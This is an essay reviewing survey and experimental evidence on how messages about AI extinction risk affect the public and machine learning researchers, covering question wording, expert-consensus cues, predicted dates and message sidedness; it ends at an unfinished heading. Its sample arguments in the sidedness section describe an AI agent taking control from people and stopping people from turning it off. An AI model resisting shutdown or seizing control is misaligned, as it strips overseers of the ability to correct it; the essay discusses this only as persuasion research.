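### Sensitive to wording, but persuadable?

A researcher who answers 19% to one question and would have answered 16% to another may have no exact number in mind, and so produces one on the spot from whatever the question makes them think of. They have not changed their mind, so the difference doesn't show that researchers are easy to persuade. If an argument had persuaded them, their answers to all three questions should rise and still be higher some days later.

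The wording effects suggest that many researchers don't have a firm estimate of the risk of extinction. Someone like Ben, who reached 10% after years of reading, should give much the same answer however the question is worded. But a researcher could be quite sure that the danger is overblown and still not know whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

The public may be even more sensitive than researchers to how a question is asked. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates in different ways to estimate existential risk from AI, and the answers differed by a factor of nearly a million. Estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. Grace and colleagues think researchers' quantitative training might protect them from an effect this large, but their survey did not include such odds.

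Changes between surveys give another hint of how firmly researchers hold their views. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, companies released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and two widely publicised open letters warned of the dangers of AI. The forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the mean estimate of the chance of extinction from AI advances rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for a version of the question about losing control of AI fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. Researchers apparently came to expect faster progress without much changing their view of the danger. This was not an experiment, and mostly different people answered each time. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that more articles of the same kind will shift the average researcher.

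AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but they do not appear to be out yet. An April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still relies on the 2023 forecasts, which researchers made before most of the recent progress in AI.

### Carrying results over to researchers

The direction of an effect is probably the same for researchers as for the public. If a page makes the public more worried, the political experiments give little reason to expect that it will make researchers less worried, unless they react badly to its named source.

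The size of the effect on researchers is harder to predict. If researchers' views shifted half as much as the public's, as policy professionals' views did, the quarter-point rise that Hoes and Gilardi found after headlines about catastrophe would become about an eighth of a point. Field's experiment was almost certainly too small to detect that, so its null result is compatible with researchers responding much as other professionals do.

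A smaller change among researchers could reflect their lower starting estimates rather than resistance to the arguments. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that triples the odds takes someone from 50% to 75%, but takes someone who starts at 5% only to about 14%. The Harvard audience began near 50%, and the median AI researcher is at 5%. Comparing changes in odds would be fairer than comparing percentage points.

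There is more reason to doubt that the ranking of arguments carries over from the public to researchers. The ranking would hold if knowledge reduced every effect by the same proportion, but a machine learning researcher knows much more about some arguments than others. After years of training models, they may have a settled view on whether AI systems will develop goals of their own, but no particular view on whether rival governments will cut corners. As an invented example, suppose that a page on harmful goals raises the public's estimates by 4 points and a page on competitive pressure raises them by 3. If researchers discount the first page by three quarters and the second not at all, their estimates will rise by 1 point and 3 points, which reverses the order.

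Researchers' starting views on AI risk probably differ only modestly by seniority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) compared survey participants by experience. Of all participants, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, compared with 56% of those with over 10,000 citations and 48% of those with twenty years or more in their field. These figures do not show how senior researchers would respond to an argument.

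No experiment has randomly assigned the same messages, including a placebo, to both members of the public and published machine learning researchers. Such an experiment would first ask participants how much they had read about AI risk and how sure they were of their view. Comparing people who already knew the arguments with people who did not, within each group, would then separate the effect of technical skill from that of familiarity. Recruiting researchers should be feasible, since 15% of those Grace and colleagues contacted took part in a survey that paid $50 and took about 16 minutes.

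Their data may already contain part of the answer. Their survey showed researchers a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system gives you exactly what you ask for, not what you want, and asked how important the problem was. Most questions went only to random subsets of researchers, and the three versions of the extinction question came at the end. If Russell's argument also went to a random subset, some researchers read a short case for AI risk before estimating the chance of extinction and others did not. The anonymized answers are public, so anyone could compare the two groups.

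## Does citing expert opinion raise concern?

A campaigner can tell readers that experts are worried without giving the arguments, a message called an expert-consensus cue. According to *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, people who don't want to work through an issue themselves often take agreement among experts as a sign that the experts are right. Most of the evidence on such cues concerns climate change, where campaigners have spent years telling the public that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate.

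### The gateway belief model

The theory behind that slogan is the gateway belief model, which van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) tested on 1,104 Americans in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. According to the model, people who learn that scientists agree become more certain that climate change is real and human-caused, and they worry about it more. These beliefs make them more willing to support action.

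At the start and end of a survey, participants estimated the share of scientists who agree and gave their own views. In between, most of them saw a version of the consensus message. Across the whole sample, including the control group, the estimated share rose 12.7 points, from 67% to 80%. Worry rose 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and support for action rose 1.7.

The model attributes only part of that last rise to the message. Its published coefficients give the following chain, starting from the 12.8 points by which the message raised perceived consensus relative to the control group:

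- belief that climate change is happening: 12.8 × 0.12 ≈ 1.5 points
- belief that humans cause it: 12.8 × 0.15 ≈ 1.9 points
- worry: 12.8 × 0.07 + 1.5 × 0.07 + 1.9 × 0.13 ≈ 1.3 points
- support for action: 1.5 × 0.08 + 1.9 × 0.08 + 1.3 × 0.19 ≈ 0.5 points

The message changed people's estimate of the consensus a lot, but their support for action by only about half a point out of 100. Even that half point is open to doubt because, as in Ward's analysis of vividness, the researchers randomized the message but not the beliefs that came after it.

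A much larger experiment, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), compared the 97% message with a control message. It had 10,527 participants, about a third of whom saw a second version of the consensus message. The effects of the 97% message, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
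| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

Studies disagree on whether the message affects support for policy. Some American studies report an effect, but a meta-analysis of climate messages, including consensus messages, found none, and the 27-country data slightly favour no direct effect. Defenders of the model can reply that it predicts an indirect effect, which the 27-country experiment could not trace because it did not measure every belief beforehand.

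The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Assuming support for action has a standard deviation of 25 points, the half point calculated above is 0.02 standard deviations, the same as the 27-country experiment's estimate. A real effect of that size could be too small for most studies to detect. It might still be worthwhile for a campaign that reaches a whole country at little cost.

Results on vaccines are also mixed. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, a consensus message raised support by 0.44 standard deviations, but the control group had only 43 people. A later paper, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, again found that a message raised perceived consensus by about 10 points, but no causal evidence that higher perceived consensus increased support for vaccination.

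### Last place in the AI Impacts poll

The best-known result for AI, however, is that the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising p(doom) among the eleven texts in the AI Impacts poll, behind even the placebo about music. Grace found this interesting because people constantly cite expert opinion in public to justify concern about extinction.

One reader of the results suggested, as an explanation, that the experts' estimate reassured many participants. The text told them that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. People who work on AI safety find 5% alarming, but the participants had just given estimates with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%.

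Suppose that every reader moves one fifth of the way from their own estimate to the experts' 5%:

| Estimate before | Estimate after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | +0.8 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 11% | 9.8% | −1.2 |
| 24% | 20.2% | −3.8 |
| 60% | 49% | −11 |

Participants' median estimate was 11%, so at least half had reason to lower theirs. The average would fall by 3.8 points, because people far above 5% have much further to move than people below it.

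The cue could fail even if readers trusted the experts far less than this. The real arguments in the poll raised the average estimate by about 1.3 points. The experts' figure was 19 points below the average, so it would cancel a rise of that size if readers moved 7% of the way towards it (1.3 / 19 ≈ 0.07). The version of the argument in AI Impacts' published list gives a range of 0.4% to 5%, and the lower end would pull estimates down further.

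The same reader doubted that the participants' first answers were sincere, since the world would probably look different if the typical person really expected a one in nine chance of extinction. If people had overstated their estimates, the cue may only have prompted them to give a number closer to what they already thought. Someone could even report a lower probability but leave more worried, having learned that experts take extinction seriously. Asking participants how concerned they were would have helped tell these cases apart.

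The explanation is plausible but unproven. The poll was too small to rank the texts reliably, and the expert text may have done badly partly because it was short.

AI Impacts has made the data public, so anyone can test this explanation. If it is right, readers of the expert text who started well above 5% should have lowered their estimates more than people who started equally high but read a different text. The comparison is needed to account for regression to the mean.

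### Citing experts who disagree

Climate campaigners can cite near-unanimity among experts, but AI experts disagree about existential risk. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers it effectively zero. A truthful message about expert opinion on AI has to summarize this disagreement, and whether it raises or lowers concern could depend on the summary chosen.

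The first three cues in this table all describe the same answers from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers. The middle column is based on the assumption that readers shift their views towards any single figure they see.

| Cue | Effect on a reader who starts at 11% | What the cue leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The median researcher says 5% | Lowers the estimate | Many researchers give much higher figures |
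| Researchers say 16% on average | Raises it | High answers from a minority pull up the average |
| Almost half of researchers say at least 10% | Unclear | About half say 5% or less |
| Experts' estimates run from almost zero to 99% | Unclear | How many experts hold each view |
| Hundreds of experts signed a warning | Probably raises it | How many experts would refuse to sign |

A campaigner who wants to raise concern would cite the average rather than the median. The average would be accurate, but an opponent could cite the median from the same survey, and readers who saw both figures might trust neither.

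The effect of citing a range of expert opinion is harder to predict. Some readers may conclude that nobody knows anything and the subject can wait, while others may be frightened that experts cannot rule out a catastrophe. In climate research, visible disagreement has mostly weakened the message. Van der Linden and colleagues cite evidence that even a small amount of perceived dissent among scientists can undermine public support for action.

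A list of signatories has the advantage of giving no number that could lower a reader's own estimate. But readers can't easily tell what share of a field signed. Four hundred names could be most of the field or a small fraction of it.

The second message in the 27-country experiment is the closest climate parallel because it reported a judgement about danger, adding that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis. It did not increase worry or support for action any further. The researchers suggest that 88% might be too low to convince people, which is discouraging for AI, where experts are much more divided. But participants had already guessed about 84%, so the message told them little new. If the public badly underestimates how many AI researchers are worried, an accurate figure could have more effect. An experiment should therefore ask people what they think researchers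 believe before telling them.

Another option is to cite a weaker claim that more experts accept. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Academics alone averaged 3.95 out of 5 on this statement, so the agreement did not depend on the safety researchers in the sample. However, only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. A reader could also accept the claim and still think catastrophe very unlikely.

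### Scientist or journalist?

Researchers can test whether citing experts changes a message's effect by keeping the content the same and varying the source. The largest such experiment on AI concerns its effects on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Two texts said that AI could cut energy use in buildings, and two warned that AI could use as much electricity as a country. In each pair, one text cited scientists and the other cited a news article.

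Participants then rated AI's expected effect on the environment from −100 to 100:

| | Scientific source | News source |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the texts moved opinion by 20 to 30 points, and their source made almost no difference. The negative texts also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points. The source had a statistically significant effect on only one outcome, a preference for refrigerators with AI features (p = 0.036). With more than a dozen outcomes, one such result is no more than we would expect by chance.

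This is good evidence that the words "a scientist" add little to a message that already contains striking figures. It is weaker evidence against citing experts in general. The news versions contained the same estimates, and the text on energy savings attributed them to a "recent news article" that reported scientific work. No version omitted a source or said how many scientists agreed. Brodeur and colleagues also planned their sample to detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations, four times the effect of the climate consensus message on worry.

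The result contrasts with the experiment on finance reviewers, who judged a paper far more favorably when they saw a Nobel laureate's name on it. A famous individual may influence people more than an anonymous scientist does, or a name may matter more to specialists, who know the person's reputation, than to the public. The two experiments can't separate these explanations because they differed in both the audience and the kind of name.

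### The extinction statement as a message

The statement that AI scientists and executives signed in May 2023 seems well suited to testing the effect of expert opinion, because it is one sentence long and its force depends largely on who signed it. But nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned people to see the statement or its signatories. Researchers have instead asked people whether they agree with it, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard.

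Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, asked 2,407 American adults about the CAIS statement within days of its release. They estimated that 59% of the public agreed with it and 26% disagreed. They randomized only the format and order of the questions. Agreement did not imply a high estimate of the danger. The most common estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was around 1%, although the median was 15% and the mean 26%.

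They had also asked about worry in April, before the statement. The share of people who worried at most "only a little bit" in daily life about AI's negative effects was 71% then and 68% in June. This very small change could have had other causes. But many participants had probably not heard of the statement before the survey, so the comparison provides little evidence about its effect on those who read it.

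In Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 342 people explained why they disagreed with the statement. They mentioned other priorities most often, in 36% of answers, and many objected to ranking AI alongside nuclear war or pandemics. About 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, though some of them worried about other harms from AI.

The experts' comparison of AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war may therefore put off some of the readers whom their names would impress. A team could test this by randomly showing people the sentence with or without the signatories, and with or without the comparison. Using all four versions would separate the effect of the names from that of the comparison. Rethink Priorities proposed experiments on the comparison, but not on the names.

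### When the readers are the experts

Machine learning researchers are an unusual audience for messages that cite expert consensus, because the experts cited are their colleagues. They have less need to rely on expert opinion, since they can examine many of the technical arguments themselves. They may also know how little thought many of their colleagues have given to AI risk.

When AI Impacts posted its list of arguments on the forum LessWrong, where many readers know the arguments well, expert opinion ranked as the least compelling. Readers raised objections that researchers might share. One pointed out that AI experts had mostly dismissed the idea of human-level AI in the past, and that a few years earlier one could have cited a near-consensus against worrying about it. Another observed that expert opinion was not what had persuaded the experts. A third replied that the experts' concern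 is still evidence, especially when it comes from people outside one's own circle.

Citing numbers could lower concern among researchers too. If everyone in the 2023 survey moved their estimate one fifth of the way towards the median of 5%, the mean would fall by 0.2 × (16.2 − 5), or about 2.2 percentage points. If they moved towards the mean instead, the mean would stay the same, but more than half of them would raise their estimates.

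A cue might work differently if researchers misjudge what their colleagues think. Someone who privately puts the risk at 10%, but assumes that everyone else in the laboratory finds the idea silly, has a reason to keep quiet. If many people do this, their silence reinforces the mistaken assumption, a situation social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. Learning their colleagues' actual estimates might then make researchers more willing to speak up or work on safety, even if their own estimates stayed the same.

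Climate research offers modest support. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, people in every country except Indonesia who believed in climate change underestimated how many others shared their views, by as much as 14.5 points in Brazil. Learning the true figure made them slightly more willing to express their opinion (0.05 standard deviations, with an interval that just includes zero), but not more willing to change how they live.

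No published experiment appears to have tested whether showing machine learning researchers their peers' p(doom) estimates makes them more willing to discuss the subject. Such an experiment would be simple to run. Experimenters would ask researchers for their own p(doom) and their guess at the median among conference authors, show a random half of them the real distribution, and then ask everyone whether they would raise the subject with a colleague. If most researchers guessed the median correctly, any effect would have to come from something other than correcting a misperception.

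## Does saying that advanced AI is near raise perceived risk?

Some warnings about AI include a date. Campaigners who choose an early date assume that people will worry more about a danger expected in two years than about the same danger expected in thirty.

### Why an early date might work

The assumption has some support from construal level theory, a psychological theory about how people picture events outside their immediate experience. *Climate Change From a Distance* applies the theory to climate and lists four ways an event can feel distant: when it happens, where, to whom, and whether it will happen at all.

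The more distant an event feels, the more abstractly people picture it. In an example from *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory*, someone going to a conference in a year may think about hearing new research, while someone going tomorrow may think about ironing their trousers.

In the same way, an office worker who hears that AI will replace people like her in thirty years might think vaguely about changes in the economy. If she hears that it will happen next year, she might think about how to pay her own rent, which is more worrying.

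However, the theory is mainly about how people picture events, and whether a concrete picture makes them worry or act is a separate question. Climate campaigners have often tried to make climate change feel closer, but *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* reports little evidence that this alone changes what people do. Many of the supportive findings are correlations, and people may feel closer to climate change because they already care about it.

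An early date can also make an event seem less likely. If readers are told that AI will replace most office workers next year and find that absurd, the event will still feel distant to them.

### Three dates for losing jobs to AI

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how 2,440 American adults responded to different forecasts of when AI could replace human workers. They randomly assigned participants to a control group, which received no timeline, or to read one of three short texts that gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060. In each text, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on policies such as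 retraining and a universal basic income.

According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), giving earlier dates for advanced AI generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies. Readers of the three texts, pooled together, were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group was, but no more supportive of the policies.

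The university's press article emphasizes the dates more, reporting that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but also that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. The pooled result probably explains this apparent contradiction, since hearing any of the forecasts raised concern a little and an earlier date did not clearly raise it further.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 2060 is the most frightening date. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and the standard error of the difference between any two groups was about

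√(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

Suppose the results had looked like this (the effects are invented):

| Text | Effect on worry, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 |
| 2030 | 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| 2060 | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| All three pooled | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 |

Only the 2060 text and the pooled texts have a significant effect here, as in the real experiment. But the effects of the 2060 and 2026 texts differ by only 0.04, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15. The published pattern could therefore have arisen even if all three dates were equally worrying.

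The 2060 result is also odd because most participants had little reason to fear losing their own jobs that year. Someone who was 35 at the time of the survey will be about 71 in 2060. Participants may have been thinking of their children, or they may have taken in the message that AI will replace workers and ignored the date. The second explanation fits the view that much of the effect comes from simply raising the topic.

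The lack of any effect on policy is less surprising. *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports three earlier experiments by Zhang in which raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers.

### Why the date made so little difference

People may not have believed the early dates, which is UC Merced's tentative explanation for the 2060 result. Or they may already have expected AI to arrive soon, so the early dates were not news to them. Their worry may also not depend on when they expect the change.

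These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Effect of an early date on readers' own forecasts | Effect on their worry |
|---|---|---|
| Early dates are not believable | Little change | Little change, unless the text gives good evidence for the date |
| People already expected AI soon | Little change, except among those who expected it late | Rises only among those who expected it late |
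| Worry does not depend on dates | Forecasts move earlier | No change |

The texts in the experiment did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses to occur, so the experiment is a poor test of whether worry depends on dates. Suppose worry rises by 0.01 standard deviations for each year earlier that people expect job losses. If readers fully accepted the dates in the texts, the 34 years between 2026 and 2060 would produce a gap of 0.34 standard deviations, which would be easy to detect. If their forecasts moved by only a tenth as much, the gap would be about 0.03, far too small for this study to detect.

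The 2060 text raised worry, which is hard to explain if people already expected AI soon. Someone who expects to lose their job in five years should be relieved to hear that experts expect it to happen in thirty-six.

Surveys also suggest that many people expected disruption but did not think it would come soon or affect them personally. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found that a majority of respondents in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedes and found that 41% expected AI to cause mass unemployment, while 28% expected artificial general intelligence, with a typical timeline of more than 20 years.

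Disbelief therefore looks like the best explanation, but Menon and Zhang did not ask how credible people found the forecasts. Asking would help, but comparing people who believed the early date with those who did not would not be enough, since the believers were probably more worried to begin with. A better experiment would randomly give some readers of each date strong evidence for it, such as a demonstration of AI doing a full day of office work. If the early date raised worry only when paired with evidence, disbelief was the obstacle. The researchers should also ask for people's own forecasts before they read anything, to identify those who already expected AI soon.

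Arntz and colleagues randomly gave some participants scientific information about the likely effects of automation on work. The information reduced concern on average, but its effect depended on what participants already believed about the future of work. An accurate forecast can reassure people who had feared something worse, as the experts' 5% estimate may have done in the AI Impacts poll.

### Making a risk feel close without a date

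In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make distant risks feel close by having people write about those risks happening in their own lives. Their two experiments covered cuts to American science funding and a cyberattack on satellites. Both used AI as a writing tool, but neither studied risks from AI.

Participants gave some details about themselves, which a language model used to write the opening of a story. For example, the participant might have to wait 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to training grants. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested phrases they could accept or ignore. One comparison group read a fixed story on the same subject. Another used the same tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

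The personal stories had these effects, in standard deviations:

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite attack (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of closeness, against the fixed story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Feeling of closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the fixed story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

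Subtracting the figures gives the effect of the fixed stories relative to unrelated writing, a comparison closer to an ordinary message test. The fixed stories made the risks feel 0.44 and 0.52 standard deviations closer but did not clearly change policy attitudes. Those changes were −0.06 and 0.13 standard deviations, and by a rough calculation both could be due to chance.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that closeness changes attitudes more when people don't yet have firm ones. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in people's views on it. Within the science funding study, attitudes changed among people who knew little about the subject and hardly at all among the rest. But the second experiment asked more attitude questions, and different ones, so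 the gap between the two topics may have other causes.

If the suggestion is right, making an AI catastrophe feel close should do least for people with settled views, including some researchers.

In written feedback, some participants said the 14-month wait helped them imagine the consequences, but others rejected it as unrealistic. Implausibility was the most common complaint in the satellite study, where one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet the satellite stories had the larger effect on attitudes. A message can evidently persuade people on average even when some of them find part of it hard to believe, so doubts about a date need not make a warning ineffective.

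Some participants also said they had focused on their own predicament and stopped thinking about the policy, much as people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups did when discussing jobs.

### From jobs in 2024 to catastrophe now

Menon and Zhang measured worry about job loss, and the date when advanced AI is expected might matter more for worry about catastrophe. People who have retired by 2060 can't lose their jobs that year, but they could still die in an extinction event.

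The effect would also depend on whether the question has a deadline. Suppose a reader thinks advanced AI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives. The chance of a catastrophe by 2035 is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. If an article persuades her that AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035, the figure rises to 16%. But her estimate of the chance that AI will ever cause a catastrophe could reasonably stay at 20%, unless she thinks an early arrival leaves too little time to make AI safe. Researchers who asked only about the eventual danger might wrongly conclude that the earlier date had no effect on her perceived risk.

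In March 2024, a text about 2026 described a future at most three years away that many readers probably found far-fetched. A text with the same date would now describe the present, so a new study would need a later date.

Early dates may also be more believable now. In Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*,

 a survey published by Anthropic, 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. But only 5% of workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by then. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, so a text that changed what readers expect for their own jobs might have more effect than one about AI in general. This is only a correlation, however, and general pessimism could explain both answers.

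Other recent surveys suggest that many people are already worried about jobs. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025, the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans in a Pew survey expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. If the 2024 experiment were repeated, participants might therefore find early dates for advanced AI more credible but learn less from them. Their earlier exposure to similar claims, known as pretreatment, would then hide some of the dates' effect.

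Nobody appears to have published a later experiment that randomly varied the arrival date of advanced AI and measured fear of catastrophe.

### Giving researchers a date

For machine learning researchers, a predicted date for advanced AI is a technical forecast in their own field, and specialists disagree widely about it. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* contrasts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025, Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. These forecasts were of different things, which is another reason a date alone can mislead.

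People disagree about when AI will reach even a narrow milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey, begun in April 2026, that asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 2037 among the public. The available evidence changed during the survey, because the evaluation group METR added a preview of a new Anthropic model to the relevant benchmark.

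A researcher who rejects the date may distrust the rest of the message, including arguments that don't depend on it. After reading excerpts such as Aschenbrenner's, some of Field's participants objected to extrapolating from trends, though they didn't necessarily have an answer to the problem of controlling a very capable system. If a precise date passes without the predicted change, critics can also cite it against the next warning.

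Leaving out dates also has a drawback, because some researchers think AGI is too far away to worry about. A message for them could give a range of forecasts and explain why the problem would matter even if the later ones are right. For example, it could point out that someone finishing a doctorate in 2026 would still be in mid-career in 2045.

Persuading researchers to expect advanced AI sooner may not make them more worried. Between Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts moved earlier but concern barely rose. A team could test the effect of dates directly by randomly assigning researchers the same argument with an early date, a late date or no date, then asking for their p(doom) and how sound they found the reasoning. Because the reasoning would be identical in all three versions, lower ratings for the early-date version would show that the date had made the message less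 credible.

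## Does presenting the sceptics' case weaken the message?

Anyone who writes a warning about AI has to decide what to do about the objections. A one-sided message leaves them out. A two-sided message includes them, and it is refutational if it also answers them. The argument that AI agents could pursue harmful goals might appear in any of these forms:

- One-sided: "Companies are building AI agents that pursue goals, and nobody knows how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. A capable enough agent with harmful goals could take control away from people."
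- Two-sided, with the objection unanswered: the same text, followed by "But people may be able to turn off any system that misbehaves."
- Two-sided, with the objection answered: the same text and objection, followed by "However, an agent can't reach its goal once it is off, so a capable one would have a reason to stop people from turning it off."

Including the objection is fairer and may reassure sceptical readers that the writer has considered it, but it may also raise doubts in readers who had none.

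### Soldiers and the Pacific war

The US Army faced this choice early in 1945, when it feared that soldiers were expecting a quick victory over Japan. *The Effect of Presenting "One Side" versus "Both Sides" in Changing Opinions* (Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, 1949) compared two radio programmes that both concluded the Pacific war would last at least two years after victory in Europe. One spent 15 minutes on the difficulties, such as the distances involved and the size of the Japanese army. The other covered the same difficulties and added four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority. It did not really refute these advantages, but it implied that the war would be long despite them.

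In each of eight companies, the researchers randomly chose platoons to hear one programme, the other or neither. They asked how long the war would last a week before the programme and again straight afterwards, disguising the second questionnaire as a request for feedback. They could match the answers of 625 men. The table shows the percentage who moved to a longer estimate minus the percentage who moved to a shorter one, after subtracting the same figure for the control group:

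| Soldiers | One side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Had expected a war of under two years | 36% | 48% |
| Had expected two years or more | 52% | 23% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |

The one-sided and two-sided programmes were almost equally effective overall, but the two-sided one worked better on men who disagreed with the conclusion and on the better educated. Education seems to have mattered more than prior opinion. Among high school graduates, the two-sided programme was ahead by about 15 points whether or not they already expected a long war. It did poorly among men who already agreed because of the non-graduates in that group, who moved by 64% after the one-sided programme and by −3% after the two-sided one.

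These subgroups were small, and by a rough calculation the 14-point gap among graduates is at most about twice its standard error. The true uncertainty is larger because the researchers assigned men by platoon, and men who live and train together tend to influence one another's opinions.

### Answered and unanswered objections

Later researchers distinguished two-sided messages that answer the objections they raise from those that leave them unanswered. In *Testing a model of message sidedness*, Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) used 17 different messages and found that versions with answered objections were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided versions and then versions with unanswered objections.

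A 1999 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found the same order. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives its results as correlations. Compared with one-sided messages, answering the objections had an average effect of +0.08 across 42 studies, and leaving them unanswered had an average effect of −0.05 across 65 studies. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of r corresponds to a difference of 2r / √(1 − r²) standard deviations:

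- objections answered: +0.16 standard deviations
- objections unanswered: −0.10 standard deviations

Both figures are differences from a one-sided message. A message that raises objections without answering them can therefore still persuade people, though somewhat less than it would without them.

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled all 107 studies, which had 20,111 participants. The positive and negative effects cancelled out, leaving an average correlation of −0.002. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a new study of the same kind would fall, ran from −0.28 to 0.27, so including the other side could help or hurt a good deal in any one case.

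Some of that width comes from mixing answered and unanswered objections. But O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at 30 choices in message design, and even among averages for a particular kind of message or audience, 90 of 93 had prediction intervals that included both positive and negative effects. Answering objections is a sensible default for a page on AI risk, but the older studies can't guarantee that it will help.

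### Inoculation

Answering an objection may also help people resist later ones. According to inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed around 1960, meeting a weak counterargument early protects a belief against a stronger attack, much as a vaccine protects against a virus. People learn from the counterargument that others might challenge their belief, and the answer gives them practice in defending it.

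Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated McGuire's first experiment with 679 Dutch students. The beliefs were ones that hardly anyone questions: that antibiotics have been of great benefit and that investing in education is important. Some students read essays that raised and answered objections, others read essays with only supporting arguments, and a control group read nothing. Between two and seven days later, everyone read strong attacks on both beliefs. Average belief, on a 15-point scale, changed as follows:

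| First essay | Before the attack | After the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections answered | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

The one-sided essays looked best at first, but after the attack they had almost no advantage over no essay. Researchers who stopped after the first session would have recommended the wrong essays. Inoculated students' scores fell one point less than those of students who had read only supporting arguments, but part of that difference arose because the inoculated students started lower. The lasting benefit of inoculation over supporting arguments alone was 0.54 points, or about 0.27 standard deviations.

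The same thing could happen with AI risk. A reader convinced by a one-sided page may later hear that people can just turn the machine off, and have no reply. However, AI risk is contested, whereas Fransen and colleagues tested only students who were already fairly sure of both beliefs. Even among these students, belief in antibiotics did not fall significantly less in the inoculated group than in the control group.

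Inoculation could also make people more resistant to warnings about AI risk. A researcher who first heard the case as a crude story about evil robots and easily refuted it might be quicker to dismiss a better argument years later.

### The AI Impacts counterarguments

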